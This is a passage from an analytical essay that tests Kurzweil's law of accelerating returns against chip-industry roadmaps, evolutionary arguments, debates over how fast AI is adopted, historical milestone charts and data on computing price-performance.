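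A new generation of chips needs better lenses, light-sensitive chemicals, measuring tools and design software from dozens of companies at about the same time. A lens maker that finishes two years early has no customers, and one that finishes late delays everyone else, so the companies used Moore's law as a shared schedule.

Starting in the early 1990s, the American industry wrote that date down. Committees of engineers drew up a roadmap that listed, for each future generation, how fine the lines on a chip had to be and what each manufacturing step had to achieve. They marked in red the requirements that no known method could meet, so that laboratories and suppliers knew which problems to work on. European and Asian firms joined later in the decade, and the international version continued until 2016. Governments also helped. The Pentagon paid about half the early budget of Sematech, a research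 consortium that American chip makers set up in 1987. In *The Long Arm of Moore's Law* (2016), the historian Cyrus Mody describes how university research was also reorganized around the industry's needs.

On this account, Kurzweil's third step leaves out the people who do the work. When one method of making chips nears its limit, companies and governments decide whether a successor is worth paying for. They might decide against it if it cost too much, if customers stopped wanting faster chips, or if a war cut off suppliers. The record of Moore's law would then be evidence of what a rich, well-coordinated industry can do for fifty years, but weak evidence about technologies without such an industry.

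The historian Paul Ceruzzi drew nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2005 article on Moore's law and technological determinism. He thought his colleagues had become too reluctant to admit that technology can drive society. Chips had improved at much the same pace through recessions, changes of government and shifts in fashion, and the rest of society had to adapt. If human decisions controlled the pace, those events should have affected it more clearly.

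Roadmaps also came too late to explain the whole trend. Moore published his first forecast in 1965, more than 25 years before the industry had a formal roadmap. Kurzweil's longer series starts with mechanical tabulators, whose makers had no curve to follow. Shared expectations may have made the later trend smoother, and perhaps faster, but something else must have caused the earlier improvement. The obvious candidate is competition, which Kurzweil also relies on in his argument.

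A shared target also cannot make a technology work. The roadmap called for factories to move to 450-millimetre wafers in about 2012, but the industry gave up on them. Chip makers had hoped to print with extreme ultraviolet light in the 2000s but did not use it in volume until around 2019. Engineers kept improving chips anyway by getting more out of older equipment. Coordination therefore seems to help most when engineers have several possible ways forward.

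The claim that people made the trend would be hard to defend if chips kept improving at the old rate after investment and coordination had collapsed, or if unrelated technologies, developed by people unaware of any trend, turned out to improve just as steadily. Evidence that progress slows whenever spending slows would support the claim.

### Does calling it a law make it inevitable?

The political scientists Fisher and Severini extend this criticism to AI. They distinguish writers who think AI will probably transform society from those who think it must. Kurzweil belongs to the second group, since he has called the singularity humanity's "destiny". They also place Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft in it. Suleyman distances himself from Kurzweil's movement, but Fisher and Severini argue that he still treats exponential growth as something technology does by itself.

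The belief that machines will become intelligent can spread without the argument from accelerating change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected the older singularity arguments in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and relied on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini note that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the researchers who conducted the survey, and that only 31 percent of those invited replied. People who already expected intelligent machines were probably more likely to answer, so the results may reflect the idea Bostrom was trying not to rely on.

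Belief also affects what people do. If a government thinks that someone is bound to build a general AI soon, it has a strong reason to build one first. Its rivals see this and speed up too. Fisher and Severini conclude that if such AI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. A forecast presented as a law can help bring about the future it predicts, and it discourages people from asking whether they want that future.

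Vinge described the same competition in 1993, but he thought the advantages of superhuman machines were so great that no country could risk holding back. He therefore drew the opposite conclusion about whether people could end the race by changing their expectations. Ending it that way is hard because each competitor has to trust the others. Even if the trend depends on human choices, no single person, company or country may be able to stop it.

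Studies of simultaneous discovery support a limited kind of inevitability. Complexity Digest (2025) describes a search by Linzhuo Li, Yiling Lin and Lingfei Wu of more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier work. They found that breakthroughs tend to be made more than once, so most would probably have happened without any particular scientist. But scientists who make the same discovery usually share journals, instruments and funding sources. The work shows that individuals are replaceable, but it doesn't show that research as a whole had to go in that direction or at that speed.

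### Does evolution head toward intelligence?

Kurzweil's law covers biology as well as technology, and many of its critics object most to the inclusion of biology. Bess says Kurzweil's universe is like an acorn that is bound to become an oak. He argues that nobody could test whether history has a fixed course without standing outside it and seeing how it ends. He also thinks Kurzweil ignores how easily history could have gone another way, for example if the Cuban missile crisis had led to nuclear war.

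Biologists have a more specific objection. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life looks as if it progresses because it began near the lowest possible level of complexity. Lineages then became more complex or, like many parasites, simpler, with no overall bias, but they could not become much simpler than a bacterium. The maximum complexity of life therefore tended to rise, while most life stayed bacterial. On this view, human intelligence is a rare accident that would probably not appear again if evolution started over.

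Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, disagreed in *Life's Solution* (2003). He pointed out that separate lineages often evolve similar traits independently. Camera-like eyes evolved in both vertebrates and octopuses, and crows and apes both use tools although their last common ancestor lived about 300 million years ago. This suggests that intelligence is useful in many ways of life. But only one species has built computers, so nobody can tell from the evolutionary record how likely that step was.

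The size of the largest brain at each date cannot settle the argument either. A single lineage that takes random steps of a fixed size typically moves a distance proportional to the square root of time, so its progress slows. But if the number of lineages grows exponentially and brains change by random percentages, the largest brain can grow exponentially without feedback. So a rising curve could come from either Kurzweil's process or Gould's. Evidence that brain size tended to increase in most lineages, including those far above the minimum, would count against Gould's explanation.

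Treating humans as a natural landmark on the curve is also a problem. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh places human intelligence at one point, or one spread of points, on a scale that runs from cockroaches through mice. He sees no reason why progress should suddenly change when machines pass it. He also notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, so the shape of the curve depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Walsh nevertheless expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

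The argument for machine intelligence does not require evolution to have a direction, because engineers try to build intelligent machines on purpose. If Gould is right that evolution has no direction, Kurzweil can no longer include the first billions of years in his trend or claim that one law covers everything. He can still rely on the computing record and on the argument that better tools help people make better tools.

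### Methods can improve faster than societies change

Even if Kurzweil is right about computing and machines become very capable, the world might still change slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish advances in AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from the time people and organizations take to use those products well. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades.

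Critics of the law cite electricity as their main precedent. Factories gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings, skills and ways to manage people. The benefits took nearly forty years to show up clearly in productivity statistics.

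Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used hospital program meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested the program, it missed about two-thirds of cases. Hospitals have good reason to test the next such program for longer, even if it is much better. Companies developing self-driving cars have to drive them a great many miles on real roads to show that accidents are rare enough, and faster chips do little to shorten that process.

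Early figures on chatbots can make adoption look faster than it was. In a survey from August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults said they had used generative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Use has grown since, but the number of users still doesn't show how much people use chatbots, because someone who asks one question a month counts as a user.

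A slow stage limits the time saved by speeding up the others. If a new drug takes ten years, including two to design the molecule, an AI that designs it instantly reduces the total to eight years. An AI a thousand times as capable saves no more time unless it also shortens the trials. Fisher and Severini report a similar argument about whole economies, in which sectors that innovate slowly hold back those that depend on them. The economist Daron Acemoglu adds that AI will help less with work such as management, which has no clear measure of success to learn from, and he refuses to forecast more than ten years ahead.

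Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept falling computing costs and even much of the fifth step. They deny Kurzweil's further claim that intelligent machines will soon make change too fast for people to follow. They also limit the first step, since a better tool speeds up the next round of invention only as fast as people can test it and learn to use it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replied later in 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written with the blogger Scott Alexander. The paper argues that chatbots spread differently from electric motors because nobody has to rebuild a factory to use one. Doctors, lawyers and programmers began using them at work without waiting for their employers to approve. Kurzweil's comparison of the telephone and the mobile phone also suggests that adoption can speed up.

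More importantly, they argue that an AI company can use its own systems for its own research without needing hospitals or courts to adopt anything. If AI sped up AI research, the systems could become far more capable while most of the economy still looked ordinary, and they might then be able to do much of the work of adoption themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that research has slow stages too, because some knowledge comes only from using a system in the world.

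The disagreement narrowed in late 2025, when members of both camps published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread within the next decade. They still disagreed about how likely that was. Both sides therefore expect slow adoption in hospitals for now, so evidence of it doesn't favor either view. Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be weaker if many industries rapidly handed high-stakes decisions to AI, if productivity growth rose sharply and stayed high, or if AI research clearly sped up as machines took over more of the work. The AI Futures Project would lose its best reply if AI did most of that research and the pace barely changed.

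## Do lists of historical milestones show acceleration?

Nobody can measure how much order or technology existed a million years ago, so for most of history Kurzweil relies on the dates of major events. He argues that if important events keep coming closer together, change is speeding up. The main objection is that recent events would also appear closer together if people remember recent history in more detail.

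### The countdown chart

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil plots events from the origin of life to the personal computer on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the next event, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The points fall close to a straight line over about eight powers of ten.

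Kurzweil expected readers to suspect that he had picked events to fit the line, which he said "does not depend on my particular selection of events". To show this, he plotted fifteen lists together, including timelines from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", and a list by the biochemist Paul Boyer. The lists differ on dates and on which events matter, so the line becomes a thick band, but it slopes the same way. Kurzweil then plotted Modis's 28 "canonical milestones", each of which stands for a cluster of related events from different lists, and these also form a line.

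### Why such a list gives a straight line

Suppose each event on a list lies at a fixed fraction r of the previous event's distance from today. If an event happened d years ago, the next one happened rd years ago, and the gap between them is

gap = d − rd = (1 − r)d

Taking logarithms gives

log(gap) = log(d) + log(1 − r)

The last term is a constant, so the chart shows a straight line with a slope of one. If r is one half, for example, a list that starts 4 billion years ago continues at 2 billion, 1 billion and 500 million years ago, and reaches 119 years ago after 25 steps.

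The fraction doesn't need to be exactly constant. The next event on the list has also already happened, so the gap between an event and the next one can't be longer than the time from the first event to today, and no point can lie above the diagonal. A point lies far below the diagonal only if two old events are very close together compared with their age, and people who write short histories of the world tend to merge such events. In Modis's 2003 version of his series, which has 27 milestones, r stays between 0.25 and 0.66 until the last step, so the factor 1 − r varies from 0.34 to 0.75. That variation is barely visible on a chart covering eight powers of ten.

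Fading memory can produce this spacing even if history never sped up. Suppose important events have always happened at a steady rate, but an event's chance of being listed is inversely proportional to its age. The expected number of listed events between T and 2T years ago is then the integral of k/a from a = T to a = 2T, where a is an event's age and k is a constant. This equals k ln 2 for every T. On average, the list therefore has as many events from 100 to 200 years ago as from 100 million to 200 million years ago, which gives Kurzweil's line.

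The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggests that both individuals and history books work roughly this way. His paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* lists major developments since modern humans left Africa, with the time left until 2040 halving at each one, but he warns readers not to take the list too seriously. He was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence, so he says he may have noticed the patterns that put it within his lifetime. He also imagines a historian in 1525 who lists Western printing in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. If the gaps keep halving, history converges in 1540.

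The lists treat recent events in finer detail than older ones. Kurzweil's own chart combines printing and the experimental method, which are well over a century apart, into one point, but gives separate points to the computer and the personal computer, which are only a few decades apart. One of Modis's milestones, dated to 430 million years ago, covers the Cambrian explosion, the first land plants, the first trees and the first reptiles, which span more than 200 million years. Another combines the fall of Rome with the Muslim conquests.

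The lists also narrow toward humans. After the first mammals, Kurzweil's points include the primates, the superfamily of apes, the family that contains humans, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*. Modis's milestones include the first orangutan. A biologist could list the ancestors of the housefly in the same way, from the first animals to the first insects to the first flies, and the entries would probably also get closer together as the groups got smaller. Kurzweil's sequence traces human ancestry but leaves out events on other branches of life during the same period.

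Still, selection can't explain all of the apparent acceleration. For more than a million years people made stone hand axes of much the same type, and it isn't plausible that a change as large as the one between 1800 and 2000 is missing from the record. Kurzweil similarly says that fifty thousand years ago, little happened in a typical thousand years. Because this comparison uses equal lengths of time, it is better evidence of acceleration than his chart, but it doesn't show what shape the acceleration had or when it might end.

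### Are fifteen lists independent evidence?

Combining many lists removes errors that differ from one author to another, such as a wrong date for the first mammals, but not errors that all the authors share. Kurzweil's historians share a viewpoint because, as Schmidhuber points out, they are all contemporaries. Fifteen modern authors can disagree about every event and still all cover the last few centuries in more detail.

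The lists also overlap. Two of the fifteen are by Modis, and he drew on at least ten of the other thirteen for the series he published in those years. Some lists cover only part of history. A timeline of human origins covers the last few million years, while a physicist's list concentrates on the early universe. Combining them spreads events across the whole logarithmic scale, whether or not any single author would have done so.

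Modis's method of forming clusters can add to the problem. In his 2025 paper, he pools 128 events, sorts them into time bins that get geometrically wider toward the past, and uses the average date of each cluster as a canonical milestone. He then repeats the exercise with the 56 events that appear more than once, averaging the dates of any that share a bin. If every bin contained an event, this second procedure would produce geometrically shrinking gaps even from a perfectly steady series. Because some bins are empty and neighbouring ones are grouped, the real timing of events can still affect the result, but the procedure favours the pattern it is meant to detect.

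The newer data are not very independent either. Modis wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates, but he ended up with three lists from his earlier study, one of them partly his own, and 25 events that he got from ChatGPT and checked himself. Four other scientists saw the list and each suggested one or two additions. ChatGPT learned from the same modern books and websites as everyone else, so its events add little independent evidence.

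Modis grants that forgetting alone could explain an exponential pattern. He recalls someone telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and he wonders whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. He answers that a handful of the most important events in 700,000 years should survive in memory, and that the milestones since the Renaissance, which largely determine his forecasts, are too recent to have been forgotten.

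This is a reasonable reply to the worry about forgetting, but forgetting is only part of the objection. Historians remember the spread of paper, the compass and gunpowder. They still have to decide whether each deserves its own entry, and they may be more generous with inventions that changed their own lives. Modis says people recognized the importance of the internet and AI at once. That may be true, but people also consider many things important that later generations leave out.

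### Exponential or hyperbolic?

Kurzweil calls the acceleration in his chart exponential, but a straight line with a slope of one on this chart means hyperbolic growth. If each gap is (1 − r) times the distance from today, the rate of events is

rate = 1/[(1 − r)(T − t)]

where t is the date of the event and T is the date of the chart. The rate becomes infinite when t reaches T. Taken literally, a list compiled in 2000 therefore puts the singularity in 2000, and a list compiled in 1900 with the same spacing would have put it in 1900.

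The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev let the data choose the end date instead. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, used Modis's 27 dated milestones because he could not find the source of Kurzweil's first chart. He turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by the number of years and obtained

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003

in milestones per year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. In a later version, Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, reports that the hyperbola accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation and an exponential for only 28 percent. He finds it odd that Kurzweil drew the curve y = 1/x to explain what a mathematical singularity is, a few pages after the milestone charts, without noticing that it has the same shape.

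The difference matters because Kurzweil also claims that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, which is an ordinary exponential. At that pace, the rate would have doubled 100 times between AD 1000 and 2000, increasing by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If a paradigm shift took five years in 2000, one would have taken about 6 × 10³⁰ years in AD 1000, far longer than the age of the universe. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil says that a paradigm shift at that time took "only a century or two". His figures imply that the rate increased by a factor of only about 30, doubling about once every two centuries on average.

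Kurzweil answers in the same essay that the rate is *currently* doubling every decade, and that the acceleration is itself growing exponentially, so the doubling time used to be much longer. This removes the absurd result for AD 1000 but creates another problem, because growth in a double exponential fades so quickly toward the past that the rate levels off instead of continuing to fall. The table shows how long one paradigm shift or milestone would take. The double exponential starts from five years in 2000 and a doubling time of one decade, and its acceleration is set to give 150 years in AD 1000.

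| Growth of the rate | 2000 | 1900 | AD 1000 | 100,000 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every decade | 5 years | 5,100 years | 6 × 10³⁰ years | about 10³⁰¹¹ years |
| Double exponential | 5 years | 96 years | 150 years | 150 years |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | 14 years | 63 years | 500 years | 49,000 years |
| Kurzweil's description | a few years | – | a century or two | tens of thousands of years |

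Only the hyperbola comes near Kurzweil's description in every period. Its rate doubles each time the years left until it becomes infinite are halved. In 2009 it had 20 years left, which gives a doubling time of about a decade near the present. But Kurzweil rejects growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. If he keeps the decade doubling as a rough figure for recent times, his milestone charts do not support extending it over the next hundred years, as he does to get 20,000 years of progress.

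### Panov's list and Korotayev's turning point

The best evidence that the pattern doesn't just reflect one author's choices comes from Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow. He compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" at about the same time as Modis compiled his, and neither knew of the other's work. According to Korotayev, the two lists have no sources in common. Eighteen of Panov's thirty sources were Russian works, and nine more were Western works in Russian translation. Only the origin of life appears in both lists with roughly the same name and date.

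Korotayev fitted the same kind of curve to Panov's list and got nearly the same result.

| | Modis's milestones | Panov's revolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 27 | 20 |
| Constant in the numerator | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| Exponent | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Date at which the rate becomes infinite | 2029 | 2027 |
| Share of variation explained | 99.89% | 99.91% |

Korotayev writes that he seriously doubted both lists, including many of the dates and choices of events, until he saw how closely the curves agreed. He now thinks they reflect a real regularity in four billion years of evolution.

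The agreement is less surprising given that both compilers lived around 2000 and described the whole history of life in a couple of dozen events. If each spread his events roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale, both exponents would be close to 1 whichever events they chose. A real hyperbolic process could also produce two different lists with the same spacing, so we can't tell from the match which explanation is right.

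The closeness of the fit doesn't settle whether the lists show acceleration, either. If someone made up a list spanning eight powers of ten by choosing each date at random between the previous event and today, a straight line on the logarithmic chart would typically account for about 97 percent of the variation. The real lists fit better because their events are more evenly spaced than random ones, but merging neighbouring events into clusters also evens out the spacing.

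A close fit also does not make the end date precise. Moving the end date from 2029 to 2045 changes the distance to an event a million years ago by less than 0.002 percent, so only the last few events much affect the estimate. Panov's method, applied to almost the same list, put the singularity in 2004, 23 years before Korotayev's date.

Korotayev also points out that his dates nearly match the population formula that ends in November 2026. He cites Alexey Fomin, who found that world population grew about 2.8-fold between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the gaps shrank by a similar factor. This pattern follows from the shapes of the two curves. If population is inversely proportional to the time left before 2027, and each event leaves a fixed fraction of that time, population must grow by the same factor between events. Any list with this spacing would give Fomin's result, even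 if its events had no effect on population.

Population stopped following its hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, about half a century before the formula's final date, and Korotayev thinks evolution as a whole has begun to slow in the same way. He therefore interprets the singularity as a turning point after which change gradually slows, rather than a point at which it becomes infinitely fast. Panov also went on to study the slowdown of scientific and technological growth.

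Milestones since 2000 have been rarer than a literal reading of Korotayev's equation implies, which supports his own view that it shouldn't be read literally. The equation implies about five new milestones between 2000 and October 2026, and a current rate of nearly one a year. Modis counts one in that period, AI in 2023. Someone could add smartphones and gene editing, but would have to explain why they belong on the same list as the industrial revolution.

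The selection objection also predicts missing milestones. If the crowding comes from the compiler's viewpoint, it should end at the date of the list, and the apparent turning point should move when someone writes a new list. There are some signs of this. Modis's 2002 analysis put the peak of change in the mid-1990s. His 2025 fit puts it three-quarters of the way from the internet milestone to the AI milestone, or around 2016. Another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, put the singularity in 1981 in a 2001 work, and Schmidhuber's 2006 list pointed to 2040. All of these dates fall within or close to the compilers' lifetimes.

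Korotayev's later paper, *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024), describes cosmic evolution as slowing down for a few billion years. Modis's 2003 series begins with the Milky Way, so it leaves out the earliest part of cosmic history. Kurzweil's law was meant to cover all evolution, so it would have to explain the slowdown Korotayev describes.

### What would make a fair test

For a fair test, researchers would need to set a rule for choosing events before looking at their dates, and use the same measure of an event's effect in every period. For example, an invention could qualify if it at least doubled the food people got from a hectare, or the energy available to each person, across a region of a given size. Researchers would also need to count events as one if they fell within a fixed number of years of each other, and compare only periods in which they could distinguish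 events that far apart. Where judgement is unavoidable, the judges should see descriptions without dates.

An easier test would be to take encyclopaedias from 1800, 1900 and 2000 and count the major events each lists for the years 1000 to 1700. If history sped up, the events should cluster around the same dates in every edition. If the pattern arises because people remember recent events better, the clustering toward 1700 should be strongest in the 1800 edition and weaker in the later ones.

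Acceleration can also be measured without a list of events. Eden describes how the physicist Eric Chaisson compares galaxies, living things and aeroplanes by how much energy flows through them per unit of mass. Chaisson finds acceleration on this measure but sees no reason to expect a sudden break. He still has to choose which systems to compare, and ending the series with a modern aeroplane may favour a finding of acceleration.

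Measuring the fastest speed at which anyone has travelled takes less judgement than choosing milestones. For thousands of years the limit on land was a galloping horse, at about 70 kilometres an hour. By 1968 trains, aircraft and spacecraft had doubled that speed about nine times, and the record has not doubled since. One quantity can't represent all of technology, so a convincing test would need several, chosen in advance and including some that might have stopped improving.

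## Has computing kept its pace from one technology to the next?

Computing is the best place to test Kurzweil's claim that growth continues when one technology replaces another, because researchers can time a computer on a standard task and look up its price, whereas choosing milestones takes judgement. On the curve he published in 2001, each doubling of price-performance takes less time than the one before, through every change of technology, so fast progress alone would not confirm his claim.

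### A break around 1944

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices, ending with the personal computers of 2006. He set the speed of hand calculation at 1, defined as adding two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds and multiplying two in 80 seconds. He compared the earliest machines by how fast they added. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, he used a formula that an earlier researcher had calibrated on real machines, and for later ones, standard test programs. His costs include both buying and running a machine.

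Linking different tests could introduce errors that build up over such a long series. To check, Nordhaus had a 1.7-gigahertz PC do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. This direct test showed that the PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person. The linked index gave 410 billion, so linking the tests had caused little accumulated error.

Computing has improved on hand calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. Nearly all the improvement came after about 1944. Before the 1940s, productivity in computing rose by about 3 percent a year, close to the average for the whole economy, and the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a clerk. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five.

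| Period | Annual growth (logarithmic rate) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation to the 1940s | 3% | 23 years |
| 1945–1980 | 37% | 1.9 years |
| 1980–2006 | 64% | 1.1 years |

This conflicts with Kurzweil's account of the early period. He reports a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, which would be a gain of about 2,600 times by 1944. At 3 percent a year, the gain would be less than threefold. Nordhaus warns that his early figures could contain large errors. Estimates for those machines differ by as much as a factor of three, and only 12 of his 32 technologies from before 1940 have reasonably reliable prices and speeds. But errors of that size can't explain a thousandfold difference. The choice of machines probably matters more, and so does the cost of the operator, which Kurzweil leaves out by measuring speed per $1,000 of machine. If Nordhaus is right, mechanical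 calculators were not on the same curve as electronic computers, and Kurzweil's exponential trend is about half a century shorter than he thinks.

The later record is uneven too. Progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s, while manufacturers were moving from separate transistors to integrated circuits, and Nordhaus could not find out why. In his series, growth continued through both this change and the earlier one to electronics, which had multiplied the growth rate by more than ten.

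Growth rates are more reliable than absolute levels in all such work. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that the vertical axis of a chart in a 2001 version of Nordhaus's study seems to be wrong by about seven powers of ten. Such an error moves the whole line up or down but doesn't change its slope.

### Faster than exponential, but on which curve?

Kurzweil's strongest independent support comes from Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They studied six measures of how well machines store, transmit and process information, and five of the series went back to the nineteenth century. They kept only record-setting machines, so they didn't need data on every machine ever sold. They then fitted this equation to each series:

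log y = (1/λ) log[1 + λ(α + βt)]

Here y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the starting level and the speed. As λ approaches zero, the equation becomes an ordinary exponential, and if λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic. In all six series λ was negative and statistically significant, so doubling times had been getting shorter.

They could not determine which faster-than-exponential curve was right. Besides the hyperbola, they tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break, which is roughly what Nordhaus had found. The pair of exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five cases out of six, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to show which curve was right. They quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that a person who can choose where to break a curve can tell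 almost any story with it, and in response they let a computer choose the break.

These curves lead to very different forecasts, because the doubling time would stay constant only if there had been a single break. Their dataset, which other researchers had published in 2006, ended too early to show which curve was right, but data from twenty more years of chips can now help.

### Wright's law

Computing is unusual for how fast it improves, but other technologies also improve exponentially. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared costs and output for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They tested two main rules. One is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The other is Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936. It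 says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

cost = Bx^(−w)

where x is the total made so far, B is a constant and w measures how fast producers learn. If w is 0.32, each doubling of x cuts the cost by 20 percent.

The test was to fit each rule to the data up to some past year and see how well it predicted later costs. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was almost as good. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. Based on average figures for the 62 technologies, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty.

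The two rules perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose cost falls as e^(−mt) while total production grows as e^(gt). Time is then proportional to the logarithm of production, and substituting this into the cost formula gives Wright's law with w = m/g. Nagy and colleagues calculated m/g for each technology, and it closely matched the w they had measured directly.

The rules differ, however, on what would happen if production slumped. Under Wright's law, costs fall because people make more, so a slump would slow the improvement, whereas under Moore's law costs fall as time passes, whatever people do. Historians have the same disagreement about whether industry roadmaps kept Moore's law going. Past data can't easily settle it, since very few of the 62 technologies had a large drop in output. The data also leave out technologies that never found a market, because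 a technology needed at least ten years of data to qualify.

The results support a weak form of Kurzweil's law, in which many technologies get steadily cheaper, but not a special role for information. Many chemicals in the 2013 dataset became exponentially cheaper, though more slowly than chips did. This counts against the claim that batteries lack exponential progress because they are chemical devices, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes from a popular book.

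In a follow-up, *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift and found that this model described the forecast errors for 53 technologies well. In such a model, each year's improvement is the long-run average plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. This is less favorable to Kurzweil, because the best forecast for a technology that has fallen behind its old curve starts from its current level and does not assume that it will catch up.

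### Kurzweil's formula and the chips people bought

Kurzweil estimated when computing would reach the scale of the brain using a fitted formula, in which $1,000 buys 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second (cps). For 2023, 3.4^1.23 is about 4.505, so the exponent is 16.03 and the prediction is 1.1 × 10¹⁶ cps. The formula gives 5.0 × 10¹⁶ for 2025 and 1.1 × 10¹⁷ for 2026. By 2026 the predicted doubling time is about 0.88 years, so price-performance should be growing 2.2-fold a year.

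To compare this with real chips, we have to decide what counts as a calculation. A chip can multiply short, imprecise numbers much more cheaply than long ones. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that his figures from 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations of a neural network, which he expected to cost at most a hundredth as much as those of an ordinary processor. A fair test should therefore count the low-precision operations that AI chips specialize in. The table uses 8-bit operations, in which each number can take 256 values.

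Most of the prices come from *Chip performance per dollar* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations, or operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so dividing by 8 gives the 8-bit equivalent. The table also includes the RTX 4090, an Nvidia graphics card for video games, and the last data point in Kurzweil's 2024 book, a Google TPU v5e at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar.

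| Chip | Year | 8-bit operations per second for $1,000 | Formula for that year | Shortfall | When the formula reaches this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 2023 | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 26 times | 2019 |
| TPU v5e | 2023 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 80 times | 2017 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2023 | 6.2 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 170 times | 2016 |
| TPU v6e | 2025 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ | 110 times | 2019 |
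| Nvidia GB300 | 2025 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ | 280 times | 2017 |

Every chip falls short of the curve by a factor of 26 to 280, which puts them four to eight years behind. Google did not sell the TPU v6e to outsiders in this period, so Epoch AI uses what Google paid its suppliers as the price. The RTX 4090 is cheap for its speed but has too little memory for the largest AI models. The GB300 reaches its peak with 4-bit numbers, so converting to 8 bits makes it look better than it is. On the other hand, Kurzweil used constant dollars, and $1,000 in 2000 was worth about $1,900 in 2025. If his formula uses dollars of around 2000, the shortfalls are a little over half as large.

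The chips' figures already include the saving that Kurzweil's factor of 100 represents, because 8-bit operations on an AI chip are the cheap calculations he had in mind. Multiplying the figures by 100 would bring the H100 within a factor of two of the formula, but it would count that saving twice. The real saving has been smaller than he expected. The H100 does about 30 times as many 8-bit operations as general-purpose ones, and the RTX 4090 about eight times as many. Kurzweil had hoped that analog circuits, which use continuously varying signals instead of ones and zeros, would make neural networks especially cheap, but so far these circuits have found only niche uses.

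The formula's growth rate is also too high, which no fixed allowance can correct. Epoch AI finds that the performance an average dollar buys, after inflation, has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023 (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last of 2025, the average rose about 2.5-fold, while the formula gives a rise of more than eightfold. If growth continued at 49 percent through 2026, the average chip would offer about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000, roughly 1/400 of the formula's 1.1 × 10¹⁷.

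Three years is a short period, and progress within it was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A supporter of Kurzweil could cite that doubling, but over a longer period the doubling time was again 1.7 years. Epoch AI finds the GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which is 5.2 doublings in nine years.

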